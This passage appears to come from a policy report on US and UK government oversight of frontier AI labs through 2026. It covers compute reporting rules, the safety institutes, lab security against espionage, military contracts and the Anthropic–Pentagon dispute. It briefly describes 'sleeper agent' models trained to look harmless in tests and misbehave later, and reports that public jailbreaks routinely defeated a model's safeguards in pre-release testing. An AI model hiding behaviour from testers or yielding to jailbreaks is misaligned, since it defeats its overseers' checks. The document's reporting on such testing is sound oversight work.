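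The government did receive some reports. That September, the bureau wrote that it had collected information through the survey, and it proposed that companies which had answered in full should report only what had changed since then. It did not publish the number of companies that replied, but it estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters. That is a surprisingly wide range for an agency that had recently questioned the developers. The bureau may have been vague to protect confidential answers, or it may not have known the number.

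The companies' answers are secret. Under the Defense Production Act, officials may not publish them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Nearly all existing models were below the threshold, so the companies probably described mostly future models and the security around them, but outsiders can't check this.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed regular reports, it called the January exercise a "pilot survey", a more modest description than the White House had given. Under the proposal, each company would email a quarterly notice and then have 30 days to answer the bureau's detailed questions. The bureau estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is very little for companies that spend tens of millions of dollars or more on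 a single training run.

The bureau also wanted to drop the condition that a cluster's machines be in one data centre, so that a company could not avoid reporting by splitting them between two connected sites. It asked for comments by 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election.

The proposal was still not final in mid-November. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2026, a public tracker still showed no final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, so the quarterly reports almost certainly never began. The only confirmed collection under the order is the January 2024 survey.

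Trump's revocation cancelled Biden's instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409. It encourages companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, and forbids agencies to require a licence or advance clearance, according to Defense One (2026). An earlier version asked for 90 days. Trump's officials may get to use a model itself if the company agrees, whereas Biden's could demand documents about it.

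### The British course

Britain put more effort into learning how to examine the models. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about the dangers of AGI, to lead the taskforce. Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in London on 24 May, less than three weeks after the White House meeting. In June he announced that their companies would give Britain early or priority access to models for safety research.

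In September, the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce to match its main interest, the risks of the most capable models. Hogarth recruited AI researchers to work inside the government so that officials would not have to rely entirely on what the companies told them. American intelligence officials had reportedly faced that problem in 2017 with Altman's claims about China.

On 1 and 2 November Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and that the risks called for international cooperation.

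The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the participating governments asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead.

China's signature mattered because American officials had spent the previous year trying to keep advanced chips out of China. The cooperation covered a list of dangers but not details of what American models could do. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should have a role in testing new models.

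Britain and the United States each announced a permanent institute in the week of the London summit. Harris, who was in London for it, announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 1 November, and the Commerce Department placed it in its standards institute. Sunak's government turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). Neither institute could require a company to hand over a model, so both relied on testing agreements. The American institute did not sign agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024.

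The US government placed its AI safety institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian scientific body that companies were used to working with. A lab could let the institute's staff examine a model without appearing to hand it to a spy agency. But intelligence agencies held the most sensitive knowledge about many of the dangers the institute studied, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and civilian testers would need their help to know what a real attacker would try. In NSM-25, issued in October 2024, Biden told the security agencies to support the institute's tests.

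In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of defence and foreign policy officials. He said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. He also announced a team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study criminal uses of AI.

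The research changed less than the new name implied, since the institute had studied weapons and cyberattacks from the start. The government used the name mostly to signal which harms it wanted people to associate with the institute. The change also brought Britain's language closer to that of the new Trump administration, which saw "AI safety" as a pretext for overregulation. That June, the administration also dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

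## Were the labs protected against foreign espionage?

In 2024, a year after the NSA announced its AI Security Center, the frontier labs probably could not have kept out a determined foreign government. RAND researchers concluded that year that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. It is much harder to establish what foreign governments stole.

### What would a spy want?

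The most obvious target is a model's weights. A lab can protect them by keeping its copies on a few guarded machines and restricting who uses them. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column, argues that unreleased models matter most because they are often more capable than any model on sale and American officials may not know what they can do.

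Training methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are three years out of date needs more than twenty times as much compute for the same result. Stolen methods could therefore help a Chinese lab make up for the chips it cannot buy.

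A valuable method may be simple enough for an engineer to explain in conversation, and it is also recorded in code, documents and chat messages. The main defence is to give employees only the knowledge their own work requires. A thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method, but can keep applying it to new models, whereas stolen weights go out of date.

A lab's plans can be just as easy to pass on. A foreign government that knew when a lab would start its next large training run, and what the lab expected from it, would have a better idea of how long it had to respond. Managers, suppliers and investors all need some of this information, so the lab can't restrict it as tightly as the weights. But it can tell fewer people and tell them later. Much of the information also loses its value once the model is released.

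An employee could give a spy access to all of these. RAND's 2024 study of weight security lists bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired among the ways to get an insider. A firewall does little against someone with a valid password, so a lab has to vet its staff and watch for unusual activity on its systems. An insider could also sabotage a model. The Cipher Brief column mentions "sleeper agent" models, which researchers trained to appear harmless in tests and misbehave later.

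### The OpenAI intrusion and the Ding case

In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designed its AI systems. The public did not learn of this until 2024. The Cipher Brief lists it among the breaches that worried lawmakers, but does not attribute it to any government. Engineers discuss their work in internal messages, so a breach like this can leak a lab's methods even if the intruder never accesses the model weights.

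The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, is much better documented because it went to trial. (He is not the Ding who wrote about China's AI strategy.) According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer to train models, but not the weights of any model.

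While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his ID card to make it seem he was at the office.

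Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 and added charges in February 2025. When the trial opened in January 2026, his lawyer argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported. The jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

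To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors also had to prove that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that they had not, and threw out all seven economic espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, but some of the prosecutors' most striking evidence dated from after the uploads. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

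On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than \$189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

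In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up programme that had invested in it, and on three related Chinese firms. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press article *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

In this case, one employee was able to copy valuable secrets for about a year at a company with a large and experienced security team. The case does not show that the Chinese government sent him or received the files. If he was stealing mainly for his own business, a security team that looked only for contact with foreign agents could easily have missed him.

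### RAND's five levels

RAND wanted companies and officials to have a common way of describing how secure a lab was. It interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff from frontier labs. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

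The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources. For each class, they asked the experts how likely an attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. They defined five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
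|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password; a record of who opens sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only; security reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that hinders copying; a programme to detect insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
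| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The same spy agency can appear in both of the last two rows because level 4 covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and level 5 covers the few it cares about most.

Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights might give a lab time to notice a theft. If the hardware let out only one megabyte a second, the machines could still send more than 100,000 words of text every second, but a thief would need over eleven days to copy a one-terabyte file. Some of the experts thought such a limit would barely affect customers, while others considered it both ineffective and very disruptive.

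RAND judged that level 5 was "currently not possible". A lab can isolate the weights it keeps in storage, but not those it uses to serve customers. The researchers recommended protecting the weights in use by developing special hardware that would let a model's answers out but not its weights, similar to the devices that protect encryption keys. They thought the most advanced measures might take around five years and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

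These are expert judgments, and the experts agreed much less about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some believed that level 3 would stop every attacker, while others believed that no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states. More than half of the 32 experts had worked at frontier AI organisations, so they knew the systems well but were not entirely independent.

RAND listed eight urgent measures, including programmes to detect insider threats and tighter control over copying, and found that frontier labs had not fully adopted them. These two measures belong to level 3, so the labs as a group probably fell short of that level in 2024, though RAND did not rate individual labs.

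A later estimate is slightly more favourable. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few might have started on level 4. The speaker acknowledged that no lab had said this publicly. Even if the guess is right, most labs would be vulnerable to routine operations by a leading intelligence agency.

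### Had China penetrated every American lab?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy, made the strongest public claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They wrote that all American frontier labs "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party, and that other powers had probably infiltrated the labs too.

The Harrises interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers and former intelligence officers, but much of the evidence they cite comes from unnamed people. Lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because "probably all of our [stuff] is being spied on". A former executive at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said legislators would want to shut everything down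 if they knew how compromised one lab "might be". Both remarks are more tentative than the Harrises' own claim.

They also point to public cases, including Ding's, a Chinese hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, and state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened sensitive cloud data. None of these cases establishes that the Chinese state copied a frontier model's weights. Employees may not fall for a deceptive email, and the Microsoft breach exposed cloud data rather than a known model. The two leaked models that RAND cites, from Meta and Mistral, ended up on the public internet, whereas a spy would presumably have kept them secret.

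On the other hand, a lack of proven cases would be expected even if China had succeeded in spying on the labs. RAND's national security experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they know of, and advanced intruders mostly stay hidden for years. The insiders may also have known about breaches that their companies never disclosed. But worried researchers are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to investigators, and they may not be able to tell a suspected theft from a confirmed one.

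The word "all" also makes the claim much stronger. Suppose there are six labs, and China has a 90% chance of having penetrated each one. If its success at one lab doesn't affect its chances at the others, the chance that it has penetrated all six is about 53%. The chances are probably linked, because the same hackers can use the same techniques against several labs, so the figure would be higher. It would still be below 90% unless penetrating one lab always meant penetrating all of them.

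The answer also depends on what "penetrated" means, since the word could cover anything from one employee passing on gossip to a hacker copying every model the lab trains. Chinese intelligence had probably obtained something useful from at least one American lab by 2025, given the scale of Chinese hacking and the labs' known weaknesses. The public evidence is not strong enough to be nearly certain that every lab was penetrated, and it is weaker still for the claim that weights were regularly stolen.

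Harris and Harris argue more persuasively that the Chinese government could know more than the US government about a lab's unreleased work, especially if the lab does not volunteer the information. Their reason is that Chinese agencies are free to try to spy on American companies, which American agencies do not normally do.

### Who should pay for better security?

A lab that spends heavily on security may fall behind one that does not. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, calls this a market failure in its advice to the Trump administration. Suppose defences strong enough to stop Chinese state hackers would set each of two labs back three months. If both adopted them, neither would gain on the other, but a lab that adopted them alone would fall three months behind, so neither has much reason to go first.

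Companies have their own reasons to protect models that were expensive to develop, but a company whose model is stolen bears only part of the damage. If a foreign military used the stolen weights for cyberattacks, most of the victims would be outside the company.

The argument from competition is strongest for the top security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a lab that wants to protect its methods at those levels to restrict researchers' travel and communication and work in shielded rooms, which would slow it down considerably. They describe the measures at the two lowest levels as good practice that imposes little burden, so competition is not a reasonable excuse for lacking them.

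The Institute for Progress proposes that the government speed up permits for very large data centres and help finance their power plants, on the condition that the companies meet security standards. Officials would also help to screen staff and to design and test defences. Since every company that wanted the benefits would face the same conditions, none would fall behind the others by complying. Complying might slow all of them relative to China, but it would also reduce how much China could steal from them.

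Government agencies can also warn a lab about attackers it doesn't know about. Biden's national security memorandum NSM-25 ordered them to give AI developers more help against foreign spies, and OpenAI added former NSA director Paul Nakasone to its board in 2024 partly for his security experience. But government involvement doesn't guarantee security. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organisations that were severely breached despite spending heavily on security, and both the NSA and the CIA have lost hacking tools.

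### What would secrecy cost?

A lab can protect its weights better and still allow outside scrutiny. A university researcher can test a model over the internet without having a copy, and a lab can let trusted testers examine the weights inside a secure building. Independent researchers who want to study a model's internals would lose the most, because they need access that a careful lab would give to very few people.

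Keeping methods secret does more harm to research. In 2017 researchers published a way to train models on human judgments of their output, which later helped make chatbots more useful and better behaved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that if one lab had kept the method secret, that lab could have used it to improve every model it trained. But researchers elsewhere would have had to rediscover the method before they could test its weaknesses or improve it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between sharing such methods and controlling them "highly contested" and do not take a side.

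Some people who want tighter security also support open models. The Institute for Progress would protect models with dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattack and biology, but wants the government to support open models that lack such abilities. However, developers may not discover a dangerous ability until after they release the model.

Secrecy can also protect a company from criticism. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. The company reportedly said it fired him for leaking sensitive information, and it is unclear from the public evidence whether the memo played a part. If staff can lose their jobs for telling officials about weak security, stricter rules against leaks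 could make a lab harder to spy on but leave its remaining weaknesses unreported. A confidential way to report problems to a security-cleared official would reduce that risk without making the lab's secrets public.

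## When did frontier labs begin to work for defence and intelligence agencies?

Google was working for the Pentagon by 2017, but most of the companies that now train frontier models began such work in 2024. That year OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each relaxed rules that had kept their models out of military or intelligence work. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic from its supply chain because the company would not drop its last two limits on how its models could be used.

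### Project Maven and the Google protest

Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 because American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. Google supplied image-recognition software. People marked vehicles, buildings and other objects in a large set of images, and a neural network learned from these examples to flag similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check.

The contract became public in March 2018, and Google said its software was for "non-offensive" uses. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. They had good reason to doubt the distinction between offensive and non-offensive uses, because once the software has identified a truck, an officer can use the truck's position to plan a strike, and Google would have no say in that.

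In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. A few days later Sundar Pichai published principles for the company's AI work. They ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Work complained that Google was refusing to help the American military while running an AI research centre in China. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge of Maven, was calmer, and later said it was better to have the dispute in peacetime than on the verge of a war. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir, and in 2020 it adopted ethical principles for military AI, partly to reassure engineers like those who had protested. By the end of 2022, Google had a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract.

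### What changed in 2024

| Month | Change | What it allowed | What stayed forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses | Military work that harmed nobody, such as cybersecurity | Developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property |
| May | Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies | Analysis of top-secret material | The known limits were technical: no internet access and no learning from agencies' files |
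| June | Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies | Lawful analysis of foreign intelligence | Weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations |
| November | Meta opened Llama to US defence and security agencies and their contractors | Military uses that its licence had banned | The ban stayed in place for most other users |
| November | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon agreed to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies | Sorting and analysing data on secret networks | The limits in Anthropic's usage policy, apart from its June exceptions |
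| December | OpenAI and Anduril, a weapons maker, agreed to work together on defence against drones | Detecting, assessing and responding to drones that threaten US forces | OpenAI's general ban on weapons |

OpenAI's old policy had banned both weapons development and "military and warfare", so a harmless project could break the rules because its customer was a military. The company said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed this.

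An intelligence analyst can't paste a secret report into a chatbot that runs on the public internet, but could give one to Microsoft's isolated version of GPT-4. The model's weights did not change as people used it, so one analyst's secrets could not turn up in an answer to another.

Because Llama's weights were already public, a foreign army could download the model and ignore the old ban in Meta's licence, while an American defence contractor had to worry about being sued. Days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted an older Llama model for military use.

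OpenAI's agreement with Anduril came closest to weapons work. OpenAI said the agreement fitted its policy because the purpose was to protect people from attack. That position is reasonable for defence against drones, which often have nobody on board, but software that can track an incoming drone could also help to track other targets, as Google's image recognition could have.

### Why did the companies change their minds?

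Rivalry with China was the reason the companies gave most openly. Meta argued that American open models should become the world's standard before Chinese ones did, and OpenAI and Anduril cited the race between the United States and China. Rivalry can't be the whole explanation, since Robert Work had made the same argument to Google in 2018 without success.

The companies also said they believed in the work. OpenAI said that some national security uses fitted its mission. Dario Amodei argued in an October 2024 essay that democracies should use powerful AI to gain a clear military advantage over autocracies. He is more likely to have meant it because he had less to gain from saying so than from signing contracts quietly.

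None of the labs gave revenue as the main reason, and it's hard to judge how much it mattered. A Pentagon contract worth up to \$200 million over two years averages at most \$100 million a year, not much more than GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The indirect business is much larger. Anthropic later told a court that losing its defence work, including sales to contractors, could cost it billions of dollars in one year.

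The war in Ukraine had shown how much damage cheap drones could do, which probably helps to explain the Anduril agreement. The war explains the rest less well, because Russia invaded almost two years before OpenAI changed its policy.

Some also suspect that the labs were courting the US government, which controlled export licences and might soon regulate them. Meta made its announcement the day before the November 2024 election, and Anthropic and Palantir made theirs two days after it. Donald Trump's victory did not cause these agreements, which take longer than that to negotiate. But NSM-25 had just directed security agencies to adopt frontier models, and the labs had reason to want good relations with whoever won.

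Unlike in 2018, the labs had a product that many agencies could use without a special project. Staff opposition was also weaker. Some OpenAI employees questioned the Anduril agreement, but no protest on the scale of Google's followed.

### The 2025 contracts

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. That summer the Pentagon's AI office gave contracts worth up to \$200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Having four suppliers made the Pentagon less vulnerable to one withdrawing, as Google had from Project Maven.

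According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in March 2025 began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers.

By January 2026, Anthropic had relaxed its rules well beyond the exceptions of June 2024. Its policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some foreign intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. The policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

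### The argument over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration had begun to call the Department of War, wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

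In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, Amodei objected partly on technical grounds. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so requiring surveillance to be lawful would not restrict it much. For example, an agency could legally obtain millions of scattered records and use a model to combine them into profiles of individual Americans.

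The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. It objected to a supplier deciding such matters. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that control of operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

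The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. No commander would want to depend on a phone call during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argues that the military can't base its plans on a crucial supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

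The mistrust grew in January, when an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might interfere. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

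On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflict, because the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

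The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater".

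### Two laws and two courts

The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two separate laws. On 9 March Anthropic sued over one of them in California and over the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in the California case on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against their reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during the war with Iran.

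The final rulings in the two courts also went opposite ways:

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | "Any person" who may manipulate it |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
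| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found the government's evidence weak. Michael had warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. But Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon is running it, or see what users type, and nobody produced evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with the next version.

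This second fear is harder to dismiss, because the Pentagon's tests of each new model before use might miss a deliberately planted "sleeper agent". But they might miss one in any lab's model, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI system whose workings are hard to inspect. The government's case therefore depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular.

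Judge Lin did not believe that mistrust was the real reason. Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, to say "I think we are very close here" on a new contract. The government later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the press reported that the NSA had begun to deploy it. Hegseth and Trump attacked the company's "rhetoric" and politics in their posts, and Michael complained in his memo about its statements to the press.

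She also found that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. His own lawyers had already backed away from that position, telling her that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The D.C. Circuit case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in FASCSA, which covers the risk that somebody will manipulate a product so that it fails to work as it should. Anthropic argued that Congress meant acts such as sabotage and inserting malicious code. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the word its broad dictionary meaning of arranging, operating or controlling. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude openly and constantly, because it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US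 Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant under this law.

Judge Katsas worried that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He also noted in his opinion that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The refusals Judge Lin describes are weak evidence about Claude Gov, because they involved a health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The judges also seem to describe Anthropic's control differently. Lin called the limits on Pentagon use purely contractual, because the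 company could not enforce them on a model already in use, whereas Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic might train into the next model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that any contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security. The majority's reading is indeed very broad, since every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests. The secretary must still have grounds to find a risk to national security, but judges who defer to him on that, as these two did, will rarely overrule him.

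The Pentagon had a milder option, which is the clearest weakness in its position. Everyone in the California case agreed that it could stop buying Claude and use another supplier. Other contractors could still have sold the Pentagon products that use Claude, so some further restriction was defensible, but this does not explain a ban across the whole government.

### The position in November 2026

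On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

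The Trump administration replied on 18 November that the case raises no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

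Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael held to his position on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, telling CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two bans in the court record. He also said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while civilian agencies can still use it.

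## What could US agencies test before a model was released?

In 2024 a US agency could test a frontier model before its release only if the developer agreed. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) reached its first two testing agreements on 29 August, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI would get access to major new models from both companies before and after their public release. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, AISI's parent body.)

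Testing before release gives a developer time to fix problems, and later tests can catch what the first round missed, such as a new way to get past the safeguards. AISI and the companies also planned joint research on how to measure dangerous abilities and reduce the risks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding, so either company could have withheld its next model from testers without penalty. NIST did not announce which models counted as "major" or how long testers would have with each one.

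### The first joint tests

AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared their findings with Anthropic before the company released it on 22 October, less than eight weeks after NIST announced the agreements. The two institutes ran separate tests on biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

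Some of the tests were quizzes. In others, the testers gave the model software tools and a task with many steps, and counted how often it succeeded. These are the main scores they published:

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK AISI: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| AISI: improving other AI models, where 100% is the most that humans achieved | 57% | 48% |
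| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

The new model was somewhat better than the others at most of these tasks. The gap in the first row is one challenge, 13 solved against 14, and NIST warned that small differences might be within the margin of error. Public challenges are also a weaker test because their solutions may have been in a model's training data. UK AISI had written 32 of its 47 hacking challenges privately.

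In biology, the model did about as well as the other models on multiple-choice research questions, and mostly far worse than human experts. But when US AISI gave it access to specialised biology software, its scores rose and sometimes beat the experts'. A tester who tried it only without the software would have underestimated what people could do with the model. UK AISI did not publish its own biology results.

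AISI tested the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Most of the publicly available jailbreaks it tried worked. UK AISI also found that it could routinely get past the safeguards, but Anthropic released the model anyway.

The published results showed no dangerous ability far beyond those of existing models, other companies' safeguards had the same weakness, and a developer has other ways to prevent misuse, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. But it also meant that nobody could count on safeguards like these to contain a later model that was dangerous.

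The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 as well before its full release on 5 December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

### What NSM-25 ordered

President Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October, two days after the Claude release. He made AISI the labs' main contact in government for safety testing and put it in charge of unclassified tests. Agencies with secret knowledge would run classified tests of their own. These were the main deadlines:

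| Agency | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
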